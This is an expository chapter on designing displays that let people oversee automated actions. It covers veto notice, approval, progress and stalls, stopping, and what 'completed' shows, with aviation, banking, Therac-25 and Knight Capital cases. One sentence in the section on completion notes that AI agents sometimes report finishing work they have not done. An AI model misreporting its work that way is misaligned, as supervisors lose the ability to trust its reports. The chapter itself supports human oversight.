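Suppose a control-room screen shows "Switching to pump B in 10 seconds" while a maintenance crew has pump B open. The operator has to see the message, connect it with the maintenance work, decide to stop the switch and press a button. The system then needs three seconds to cancel. These times are illustrative.

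| Stage | Operator already watching the message | Operator busy at another screen |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Understand | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Decide | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Act | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| System stops | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Total | 13 seconds | 23 seconds |

Ten seconds is too short even for the operator who is watching. Pressing the button takes two seconds and the system takes three to stop, which leaves five seconds to notice the message, understand it and decide. The countdown is also misleading when it shows "2 seconds", because it suggests that there is still time to stop the action when the system needs three seconds to do so. A countdown to the last moment at which the system can accept an order to stop would be more useful.

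In real emergencies, trained people can take far longer than ten seconds to notice and understand an unwanted action. Olson describes the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, in 1995, who entered the wrong radio beacon into the flight computer. Under time pressure, they took almost a minute to realise that they were flying nearly 180 degrees off their intended course. The aircraft later hit high ground. The crew had no countdown to draw their attention, so the case does not measure how quickly people respond to one.

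Designers should therefore measure how long the whole response takes people who are busy with their usual work, and allow enough notice for slow responses. If the notice period only matches the median response time, half the attempts to stop the action will come too late.

Longer notice has drawbacks too. Dekker and Woods studied a proposed form of air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Working controllers, pilots and dispatchers learned the proposed rules, then worked through simulated incidents together. Controllers found early intervention hard to justify and hard to fit into their workload, but if they waited, they had to take over a situation that might be getting worse. Software that flagged exceptions did not solve this problem, because it typically flagged them too early or too late. A veto period is likely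 to have the same problem. If a system announces actions long before they are certain, it will withdraw many of the announcements, and supervisors may stop reading them.

When no practical notice period gives the supervisor enough time to veto an action, the designer can require approval or make the action easy to reverse. Some actions have to start quickly whether or not the supervisor agrees, and the display should not offer a veto for them that nobody could use in time.

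### Notice in a fighter aircraft and a car

The US Air Force began fielding an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the remaining time shrinks and meet when the recovery is due to start.

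This display gives only a few seconds' notice, but it takes less time to understand than the pump message because the pilot is already looking through the head-up display and the chevrons have only one meaning. The pilot can pull up before the chevrons meet or override the automatic recovery. The notice is short because a system that intervened earlier would interfere with deliberate low flying. The recovery also can't wait for the pilot's approval, since one of its purposes is to save a pilot who has lost consciousness.

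UN Regulation No. 171 covers cars that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver starts, those that the car proposes and the driver confirms, and those that the car starts itself. Before the car starts a lane change itself, it has to inform the driver, who can override it by steering. A driver who is watching the road may notice the message quickly but still needs time to check the mirrors. The display therefore has to show at least which way the car will move, because that determines where the driver should look.

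An alert can also warn that the automation is about to stop performing an action. According to Rosenkrans, the FAA's 2006 guidance discussed alerts for an autopilot that is holding a sustained correction against ice, unbalanced fuel or uneven engine thrust. The alert, which some specialists call "bark before bite", lets the pilot take control before the autopilot disconnects on its own. Such an alert would have addressed the danger in Norman's example of the China Airlines 747, whose autopilot kept correcting until it could correct no further.

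### Why pilots approve faulty proposals

An action awaiting approval does not start until the supervisor agrees, so the supervisor does not have to intervene in time to stop it. Approval works as a check only if the supervisor can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Olson and Sarter (2001) found in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* that experienced pilots often could not.

In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents each while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene. There were two main types. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the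 automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot does not expect, by doing less, more or something different. Olson and Sarter also varied the time pressure and whether the display used text or graphics.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed actions go ahead. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, most of all when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system combined with pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Every descent contained a conflict, so a pilot who caught one early had a reason to look for others. In everyday flying, where most proposals are sound, pilots may be less suspicious.

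According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, instead of scanning all the instruments. This helps to explain why extra actions are hard to catch. Suppose air traffic control moves an aircraft to a parallel runway. When the pilot enters the new runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits for the descent because those limits may no longer apply. The controller still expects the aircraft to obey them. The pilot confirms that the new runway is in the computer, but has no reason to look for a deletion that nobody requested. An approval screen could help by listing everything that will change, including changes the person did not ask for.

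Olson's (1999) doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation also contributed to missed conflicts. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The low-trust finding is evidence against the view that people approve bad proposals because they trust automation too much. Telling pilots to be more suspicious of the automation may therefore not help unless they can see what it is about to do.

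Making approval easier can also weaken it. Olson cites a 1999 simulator study of a system that automatically loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers. Pilots who used it knew less about the state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice when a clearance told them to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some presumed the autopilot was faulty and spent time troubleshooting it. Entering the altitude by hand may have been useful partly because it made pilots think about the number.

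### The Citibank payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to the cosmetics company Revlon's lenders. It sent them nearly $900 million, almost all of it the bank's own money, after three people had approved the transaction.

Judge Jesse Furman set out the details in a federal court decision of February 2021. Some of Revlon's lenders were leaving the loan, and Citibank's software, Flexcube, could not easily pay the interest while keeping the rest of the loan in place. The staff therefore entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and tried to direct the principal to an internal account so that it would stay in the bank. They had to enter that account in three fields, but entered it only in the one labelled "principal".

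A contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in the United States gave final approval. All three believed that the one field was enough. Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank and a prompt to continue. The warning did not include the amount, and the staff expected some money to leave because they were paying interest, so it fit both the payment they intended and the one they were about to make. Citibank discovered the mistake the next day.

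Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. Hill (2022), in *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*, reports that an appeals court overturned the decision in September 2022 and called the result a "huge windfall" for the lenders. The bank won this ruling more than two years after the payment.

Citibank relied on repeated checking, which works well when the checkers make independent errors. If three people each independently miss one faulty payment in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If they share a mistaken belief about the software, a faulty payment that gets past the first will probably get past the others too, so the combined rate may stay close to one in ten. Adding a fourth approver with the same screen and the same belief would probably have achieved little. A screen showing "$894 million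 will leave the bank" would have let each approver compare that amount with the $7.8 million they intended to send.

### Choosing between approval and notice

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred automation that cannot act without their explicit consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards automation that acts on its own when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or faced a less critical task. About 78% said that automation had surprised them at some point. However, Olson and Sarter's experiment suggests that a consent button gives pilots less control than they may think.

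The two methods differ most when the supervisor is absent or busy, because only the approval method then holds the action back. Requiring approval is therefore safer for a payment or deletion that can wait, but more dangerous when delay causes harm, such as when a fighter jet is about to hit the ground.

Approval also costs time and attention on every action, including all the sound ones. Asking is worth that cost when:

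chance of a fault × loss from a fault × extra share of faults that approval stops > cost of asking

Suppose that one action in 500 is faulty and that each fault costs $50,000. An attentive approver stops 60% of the faults, while a supervisor who only receives notices stops 20%. Approval then saves an average of $40 more per action than notices do, which could easily justify a short interruption. But after hundreds of sound requests, the approver may begin to agree out of habit. If they then stop only 25% of the faults, the advantage falls to $5 per action, and each request still interrupts them. Designers of AI agents that ask permission for each step face the same trade-off.

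Operators are more likely to approve requests out of habit when every request looks alike. Under the NRC guidelines, an operator who must authorise the next task should be able to see what the automation has done and still has to do, judge whether the conditions for continuing hold, and see the valid options and their implications. The options may include going back to an earlier task or skipping one. This gives the operator something to evaluate at each pause, whereas an operator can answer a prompt that shows only "Continue?" without looking at the plant.

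## Actions in progress: progress, stalls and stopping

A supervisor watching an action in progress has to decide whether to leave it alone, investigate it or stop it. The right choice depends on which of four conditions the action is in. A moving action advances at about the expected rate. A slow one advances but will finish late. A stalled action has stopped advancing, although the system still sends reports. An action's status is unknown when the system stops reporting, because the action could be moving, stalled or finished.

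A display can distinguish these conditions by showing when the last report arrived and when the system last finished a piece of work. Suppose a program is copying 900 patient records to a new database. It normally copies 15 records a minute and sends a report every 10 seconds.

| Last report | Last record finished | Recent rate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds ago | 8 seconds ago | 15 a minute | Moving |
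| 6 seconds ago | 12 seconds ago | 4 a minute | Slow |
| 6 seconds ago | 14 minutes ago | None | Stalled |
| 14 minutes ago | Unknown since then | Unknown | No longer reporting |

A screen that showed only "412 of 900" could look the same in all four cases.

Without progress information, people have to guess whether a system is still working. *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026) describes people using AI to generate 3D environments. Generation took 8 to 16 minutes, and sometimes more than 30. One participant could not tell whether the system was still processing, had frozen or had hit an error. Another kept checking other tabs and hesitated over whether to refresh the page or start again. According to *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people tend to interpret a long wait as deliberation if they expect a complex task, and as failure if they expect a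 quick answer.

### Heartbeats and the age of a report

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the heartbeats stop, the display can warn the supervisor that the action's status is now unknown.

The designer has to decide how many missed heartbeats should trigger the warning. Suppose a program sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the network loses one in 100. A warning after a single miss would give a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If the display waits for three misses in a row, false alarms come only about every four months, but the supervisor learns of a real failure about 20 seconds later. This calculation assumes losses are independent. Real networks often lose several messages together, so false alarms would be more common.

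A heartbeat has to come from the part of the program that does the work, as the alarm failure at FirstEnergy showed. Even then, it doesn't show that the work is advancing, so each heartbeat should also include a count, such as the number of records copied. If heartbeats keep arriving with the same count, the action has stalled.

The display should use its own clock to calculate the age of the last report. If the remote program supplies the text "updated just now", that text will stay on the screen after the program fails.

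Deciding when to call an action stalled is harder because normal steps vary in length. If one record in 200 normally takes more than a minute, a one-minute limit would produce four or five false warnings while the program copied 900 records. A display can reduce the harm by showing "this record is taking longer than usual" after one minute and "stalled" only after a much longer delay.

### What four kinds of indicator prove

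| Indicator | What makes it change | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Spinner | Usually an animation on the user's own screen | The distant process may have stopped |
| Percentage | A count of finished work, or an estimate of elapsed time | The remaining work may be slower, or the estimate wrong |
| Step list | The system passes from one step to the next | A long step looks the same whether it is moving or stalled |
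| Trend line against a goal | New measurements of the result | The automation may be working ever harder to get that result |

A spinner often shows only that the screen is still updating. A percentage based on a count of finished work is better evidence of progress, but it may be a poor guide to the time remaining. If a job has ten steps and the last takes as long as the other nine together, the display will show 90% when the job is half over. A list of steps avoids that false precision, but a supervisor also needs to know how long the current step has been running and how long it usually takes.

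A trend line shows whether a physical process is on schedule and whether it is speeding up or slowing down. For example, if a tank should reach 80 °C by noon, the display can plot measured temperatures against the planned ones. The latest point needs a timestamp, because a flat line may mean either that the temperature is steady or that the sensor has stopped reporting.

There may be no single correct percentage for an AI agent's progress, because the amount of work left isn't fixed. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this by having models continue several times from the same point in their reasoning. The continuations differed in length, so the same point could represent a range of progress values. The paper also found that a simple program could read information about progress from the models' internal states. A progress bar could use this information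 to show an estimate, preferably as a range.

Asking the agent how long a task will take is less promising. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), the time estimates models gave before agentic tasks were 5 to 10 times too long. A progress bar timed to such an estimate would have reached only 10% to 20% when the work finished.

### Experiments on progress indicators

Early researchers mostly studied whether people liked progress indicators. Myers had 48 people compare two versions of a simplified transport management program in *Using Percent-Done Progress Indicators to Enhance User Interfaces* (1985). The versions differed either in whether they had progress indicators or in whether their response times were constant. People rated the version with indicators significantly higher, and 86% said they liked the indicators. Myers also expected the indicators to reverse people's preference for constant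 response times, but the results were not statistically significant.

Myers pointed out that a static "busy" picture, such as an hourglass, can't show whether a program has crashed. A typical progress indicator can, because the program has to update it and the updates stop if the program crashes. But if updates normally come every few minutes, a motionless bar is weak evidence of a crash.

*Information Technology Progress Indicators* reports a later experiment in which participants preferred a bar that moved steadily to one that stalled, and judged the process to be shorter when the bar moved steadily. In a second experiment, showing an explanatory message when the bar stalled improved people's perceptions. For a supervisor, that message is useful only if it gives the actual cause, because software that displays "finalising, please wait" whenever a bar stops will make a real stall look normal.

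Showing slow progress can also make people give up. *The impact of progress indicators on task completion* varied the speed of a progress display in online questionnaires, and more people quit when the early feedback indicated slow progress. The respondents were doing the work themselves, so the result may not apply to people supervising automated actions. But it gives designers a motive to make progress bars move quickly at first, which would make the bars less useful for judging whether an action is on schedule.

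More recently, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used AI agents daily. Participants found it very hard to predict how long a run would take, and one said that it could finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent to catch errors. This sometimes worked, and one of them stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the agent's running record of its reasoning illegible. One participant regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

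Pu and colleagues then built a side panel that picked out the agent's decisions during a run and suggested directions to explore. Sixteen people did tasks with and without it. With the panel, they spent less time switching away from the task and felt more involved in the agent's work, but perceived a higher mental workload. Neither this study nor Myers's experiment tested whether people could tell a slow run from a stalled one. The argument for showing the age of a report therefore relies more on logic and accidents than on experiments with progress bars.

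### How automation can hide trouble

O'Hara and colleagues give the example of a controller that keeps a tank of water at a set level. If the tank leaks, the controller pumps in more water and the level stays the same, so the operators may not know about the leak until the pump can no longer keep up.

The following figures are illustrative. The tank holds 10,000 litres and normally needs 40 litres a minute. The pump can supply up to 100 litres a minute, and the leak grows by 10 litres a minute every hour.

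| Hour | Leak, litres a minute | Pump output, litres a minute | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 70% |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| 6 | 60 | 100 (maximum) | 70% |
| 8 | 80 | 100 (maximum) | 58% |

An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong for six hours, and by then the pump has no capacity left. An operator who also watched pump output would see the problem much sooner, since output is 75% above normal by the third hour. The display should therefore show how hard the automation is working and how close it is to its limit, as well as the result.

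Once the level falls, the pump reading also helps operators work out quickly whether the automation or the tank has failed. If the pump is running at its maximum, they should look for a leak. If it has stopped, they should check the pump and its controller first.

### China Airlines flight 006

The 747 in Norman's 1989 example got into trouble in a similar way. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the flight from its data recorder. On 19 February 1985, the aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. The autopilot turned the control wheel left to compensate, but it could move only the control surfaces on the wings, not the rudder, which pilots use to counter uneven thrust.

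| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft's bank | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | About centred | Level | Three engines speed up and the fourth does not |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | The autopilot is compensating |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left | The fourth engine has lost all power |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | About 3° left | The autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level | The aircraft is rolling to the right |
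| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right | The aircraft has begun to descend |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left | 64° right | The captain switches off the autopilot |

The captain stabilised the aircraft at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the flight instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. It also concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

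The timeline supports both conclusions, but for different parts of the flight. Until about 10:14, the captain's main instruments gave little sign that the aircraft was becoming hard to control. The bank was close to level, and the heading had changed by only about 4° in nearly three minutes. The captain knew the airspeed was falling, but only the control wheel showed how much the autopilot was compensating, and the captain did not normally check it. After that, the attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator, showed the growing bank, but the captain was concentrating on the falling speed and missed it.

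By 10:13:10 the autopilot was already using about 87% of its available wheel movement. An alert at that point, when the aircraft was still nearly level, would have come 100 seconds before the captain switched the autopilot off. Another gauge might have helped less, since the captain was already overlooking one directly in front of him.

### The Dalmellington fault

Poor feedback can also lead a person to repeat a command, which can be costly. One example is a fault in Horizon, the UK Post Office's branch accounting system. The High Court examined the fault when subpostmasters, who run local branches, sued the Post Office.

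Some subpostmasters also ran small "outreach" services, for example from a van or village hall, and used Horizon to record cash they sent there. In 2015 the subpostmaster at Dalmellington tried to transfer £8,000. According to the High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), this is how the transfer became £32,000:

1. Horizon logged the user out but failed to close an earlier log-on process, which stayed on its list of unfinished work.
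2. The user logged back in and recorded the transfer.
3. Horizon found the unfinished process on its list and treated the transfer as incomplete. It left the delivery screen open with the Enter key active.
4. The user pressed Enter three more times. Each time, Horizon recorded another £8,000.

The screen still looked as if the transfer was waiting for confirmation, so pressing Enter again was reasonable. The correct status was "completed", and a message such as "£8,000 transferred at 10:08" would have given the user a reason to stop.

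Fujitsu, the company responsible for the software, found 112 possible cases over about five years. The Post Office or the subpostmaster had corrected 108 of them at the time, and the court found no evidence that affected subpostmasters ultimately had to pay for these shortfalls. But the corrections did not expose the fault, and more than 90 incidents occurred before 2015 without a call to Fujitsu's specialist support team. The judge, Peter Fraser, noted that the result looked exactly like human error.

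### Giving each command an identity

Designers can prevent this by giving each command a unique identifier. The receiver keeps a list of the identifiers it has processed. If a command arrives with an identifier already on the list, the receiver returns the earlier result without acting again. Programmers call such a command idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

The software has to create the identity when the user starts the transfer. If it creates a new one each time the user presses Enter, the receiver will treat four presses as four separate transfers. The receiver also has to check the list and add the new entry in one operation. Otherwise two copies that arrive together could both pass the check before the receiver records either.

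Every pouch of cash had a barcode that was supposed to be unique, and Fujitsu found the past Dalmellington cases by searching for duplicate barcodes. If Horizon had checked for duplicates before recording each transfer, it could have rejected the repeats.

Another Horizon fault shows that an identity prevents duplicates only if the software checks it correctly. When a branch received a pouch, the software was supposed to check whether anyone had already recorded it. In August 2010 staff at one branch processed the same pouch on two counters, and Horizon accepted it both times. A programmer had given the pouch number the wrong name in the database query, so the check treated every pouch as new. To catch an error like this, testers have to send the same command twice and confirm that the second one has no effect.

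Disabling the button after one press is less effective than checking each command's identity. It stops repeats from that screen, but not from a second counter or from a user who restarts the program after losing a reply. With the identity check, the supervisor can safely repeat the command, and the display can show "already transferred at 10:08; nothing more sent".

### Stopping an action

A stop order has its own status, which a display should show. While the stop is only requested, the system may not have received the order. Once the system begins to act on the order, the action is stopping but may still cause new effects. After the action has stopped, it will cause no new effects, but those it has already caused remain.

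Suppose an AI agent is moving 120 guests out of a flooded hotel. For each guest it books a room at a second hotel, cancels the original room and sends an email. The supervisor then learns that only the basement is flooded and presses "Cancel" because the guests can stay.

| Time | Stop request | Guests already moved |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Requested | 58 |
| 10:00:03 | Stopping; the agent is partway through guest 60 | 59 |
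| 10:00:08 | Stopped | 60 |

If the screen now shows only "Cancelled", the supervisor may think that all 120 guests still have their original rooms, when half of them do not. A better message would be "Stopped at 10:00:08: 60 guests moved, 60 not moved", followed by what the supervisor can still reverse:

- The second hotel will cancel its 60 bookings free of charge until 18:00.
- The original hotel can restore 55 rooms but has resold the other five.
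- The agent can't recall the 60 emails, so those guests need another one.

Reversing the move is a new job, and each part of it can fail. The supervisor should secure the original rooms before giving up the new ones. Five guests' original rooms are no longer available, so the supervisor may decide to leave those guests at the second hotel.

The agent finished moving guest 60 before it stopped, because stopping partway would have left that guest with two rooms. If it had cancelled the old room before booking the new one, stopping partway could have left the guest with none. Designers should therefore choose points where an action can stop safely, and the display should show when the next one is due. If the supervisor can't wait that long, the display should offer an immediate stop and list what it will leave unfinished.

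Stopping automation is riskier when it is holding something steady. When the captain of flight 006 switched off the autopilot, the control wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds, which removed the autopilot's correction while the aircraft was already banked at 64°. The 747 training manual told pilots to adjust the rudder until the wheel was nearly centred before disconnecting the autopilot, so the rudder would already have taken over the correction.

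## Completed actions: what "done" does and does not show

When an action ends without being stopped, most displays show a single word such as "completed" or "done". The word may mean any of four things, each of which can be true while the next is false: the program running the action has ended, the device has acknowledged the command, the action has had its intended effect, or the effect has lasted.

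Suppose a control system starts a backup pump that should move 50 litres of cooling water a second around a loop.

| What "completed" means | Evidence it needs | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The start program ended | A closing entry in the program's log, with no error | The program sent the command and ended without waiting for a reply |
| The pump's controller acknowledged the command | A message that the motor has power | The motor is turning, but a closed valve blocks the water |
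| The water is flowing | A flow meter in the loop reads 50 litres a second | The pump may overheat and shut down ten minutes later |
| The flow has lasted | The meter still reads 50 after an hour, and the reading is recent | A later fault could still stop the pump |

The program's own report is the weakest evidence that an action is complete, and AI agents sometimes report finishing work that they have not done. How much more evidence a supervisor needs depends on the next decision. An operator who is about to switch off the main pump needs the flow reading, while one who is about to send the repair crew home needs to know that the flow has lasted. A display can serve both by showing the measured result, such as "Flow 50 litres a second since 14:06", instead of "Completed".

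### An update that did not last

A correct "completed" can become false within moments. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a failure at Amazon's cloud-computing business on the night of 19 October 2025. It began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the internet's directory of network addresses. One Amazon program regularly writes new plans for DynamoDB's directory entries, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. That night, two of the copies interfered with each other:

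1. Copy A checked that its plan was newer than the one in place and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. Copy B applied a much newer plan to all the entries and finished.
3. Copy A reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
4. Copy B, tidying up after its own update, deleted old plans, including the one that copy A had just put in place. This removed every address from the entry.

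From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB could not connect to it. The automation could not repair the entry, so engineers restored the directory themselves by 2:25 a.m.

Copy B's update had completed, and a check immediately afterwards would have confirmed it. Only a later check could have found the problem. The case illustrates an effect that did not last. It is not evidence that a display misled anyone, because AWS does not describe what its engineers' screens showed.

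In the same outage, some actions finished without a usable result. For several hours that morning, Amazon could launch new virtual servers, but their network settings arrived late, so customers had "launched" servers that could not communicate. Another Amazon service put some of these servers to work too early. Its automatic health checks then alternated between failing and passing, so the service kept removing equipment and putting it back. When results can alternate like this, a display should wait for several passes in a row before showing an action as completed.

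### The Therac-25 dose reading

Even a measurement of the effect can be badly wrong. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. In three of them, the console showed little or no dose and the operator resumed the treatment.

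One of these happened in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The patient was due to receive 180 rads, a normal dose. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The screen showed the corrected entry, marked the settings "verified" and displayed "beam ready". But she had made the correction within about eight seconds, too fast for the software to register it fully. Some parts of the machine were now set for electrons and others for X-rays, which require a beam current about 100 times greater.

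The operator turned on the beam, and after a moment the machine shut down. The console showed "Malfunction 54", a "treatment pause" and a dose of 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine shut down again with the same messages. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second beam hit him. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died of complications five months later.

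Resuming looked reasonable because everything the operator knew pointed to an interrupted treatment:

1. The dose reading was low. The beam was so intense that it overloaded the ion chambers, the sensors that measured the dose, and overloaded chambers gave a low reading. The console did not indicate that the radiation was beyond their range.
2. The error code did not contradict the reading. A sheet on the machine explained Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. Even someone who knew that would have looked at the 6 units and concluded that it was too low.
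3. The machine treated the fault as minor. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset, but a "treatment pause" kept all the settings and let the operator resume with one key, up to five times.
4. Operators were used to harmless stops. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had learned in training that an overdose was virtually impossible.
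5. The operator could not see or hear the patient, who was in a shielded room. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken.

A treatment that had gone far beyond what was intended therefore looked as if it had barely begun. The lamp at Three Mile Island showed only that a command had been sent, whereas this reading came from a sensor. To interpret it correctly, the operator needed to know the sensor's limits as well as the reading's source.

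| Accident | Console after the first attempt | Operator's response | Later estimate of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | "No dose", treatment pause | Resumed four times | 13,000 to 17,000 rads |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 6 of 202 units, treatment pause | Resumed once | 16,500 to 25,000 rads |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | No dose, treatment pause | Resumed once | 8,000 to 10,000 rads |

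Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue". They put more weight on poor software engineering, the removal of earlier machines' hardware safeguards, and AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries. Tyler supports their view in part, because the beam could deliver an overdose in less than a second. No console message could have prevented the first overdose there, though a better one might have prevented the second. At Yakima, AECL's preliminary measurements suggested that the fault delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads at a time, so resuming roughly doubled the patient's dose.

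After the Hamilton accident, Canadian officials told AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend the treatment, so that operators could no longer continue by pressing "P". AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. It agreed only after the later accidents to make every fault in the dose-measuring system suspend treatment, to replace the cryptic codes with meaningful messages, and to add a circuit, independent of the software, that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse.

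The Therac-25 detected that something was wrong with the dose, though it could not detect that it had given an overdose. That was enough to justify a message such as "Dose unknown. Check the patient before continuing." Instead, it showed the operator a precise figure of 6 units, although it had no reliable measurement of the dose.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

An action with many targets can succeed on most of them and still cause a disaster. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software update reached only seven of its eight servers.

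The account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock trading. The servers split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight began installing the new software on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

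The eighth server still had Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the marker that had once activated Power Peg, so an order with that marker would start the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg was also broken. It originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg.

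On 1 August the eighth server received 212 of these orders and kept trading after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled, but this information did not reach the software sending them, so it could not stop the trading.

Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Marked orders kept arriving, so those servers started running Power Peg too. Going back to an earlier version is a common response to a bad update, but a list of the version on each server would have shown that the problem was on the eighth.

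Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The order does not mention any display of the update's status, but it concludes that a simple double-check could have identified the missed server and averted the loss. A completion message could have prompted that check by reporting "7 of 8 servers updated. Server 8 is running the old version."

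The total in such a message has to come from a separate list of every server that should have the software. If the update tool counts only the servers that the technician selected, it will report "7 of 7". The tool should also check which version each server is running, because a record of files sent shows only a commanded status. The message also has to name the servers that were not updated, because "88% complete" sounds close to success even though, in this case, the whole loss started with the remaining 12%.

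Missed targets become normal as the number of targets grows. If each update succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance that every target succeeds = pⁿ

| Targets | Chance that all succeed, if each succeeds 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|
| 8 | 99.2% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |

An update to 1,000 targets is more likely than not to miss at least one, even though the update is very reliable for each target. Real failures tend to happen together, so a run with no failures is more likely than the table suggests, but a run that does have failures will tend to miss more targets.

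Whether a partial result is acceptable depends on how the targets relate to each other. If a program has sent 40 of 60 invoices, those 40 are still useful. But if servers have to interpret the same orders in the same way, a display should not show their update as completed until all of them match. The display should also distinguish between targets that failed, targets the system never tried and targets it cannot reach, because a supervisor would retry the failed ones, add the untried ones to the job and check the unreachable ones before doing anything to them.

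### Keeping finished actions visible

Supervisors return to finished actions to avoid repeating them, to reverse them or to find out what went wrong. A record that supports all of this gives the time the action ended, what it changed and what the supervisor can still undo. An online shop's record of a price change might read:

- Ended at 14:02. 1,198 of 1,200 products have new prices.
- Items 311 and 872 still have their old prices because another user had locked them.
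- You can restore the old prices until 18:00. This will not change the 31 orders that customers have already placed.

As with the emails in the hotel example, undoing the change leaves some of its consequences in place. A supervisor who doesn't know about the time limit may wait too long.

The NRC guidelines advise designers to avoid irreversible actions on stored data and, where practical, to postpone destructive ones. For example, a "deleted" file can go to a holding area until the user gives a separate command to destroy it. The removal is then completed but the destruction is still pending, and the display has to show both. "Moved to the bin; permanent deletion on 12 March" does this, while "Deleted" may stop someone from looking for a file they could recover.

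For computerised procedures in nuclear plants, the guidelines call for showing whether each step was completed and recording the path the operators took. Timestamps can help investigators afterwards. This record is also useful if the computer fails partway through a procedure, because operators who switch to paper need to know which steps they have finished. One suggestion is to print a status sheet automatically every minute.

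A screen that keeps every finished action will eventually hide the unfinished ones. Terma's spacecraft control system, which Armitage and Kalicharan describe, deals with this by keeping a working list and an archive. When the working list is full, the system drops the oldest completed commands. It never drops an unfinished one, and if necessary it lets the list grow and warns the user. The archive stores the details of every command at every stage of verification, which takes considerable disk space.

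How long to keep an archive depends on how late harm can appear. The Therac-25 in Yakima injured another patient in December 1985, a year before the accident in the table. Staff did not recognise her skin reaction as abnormal until January or February, and by then they had thrown away the slotted trays that might have explained its striped pattern. Some of the tissue damage took six to eight months to develop. An earlier accident in Marietta, Georgia, left no paper record of the treatment because the printout feature was switched off.

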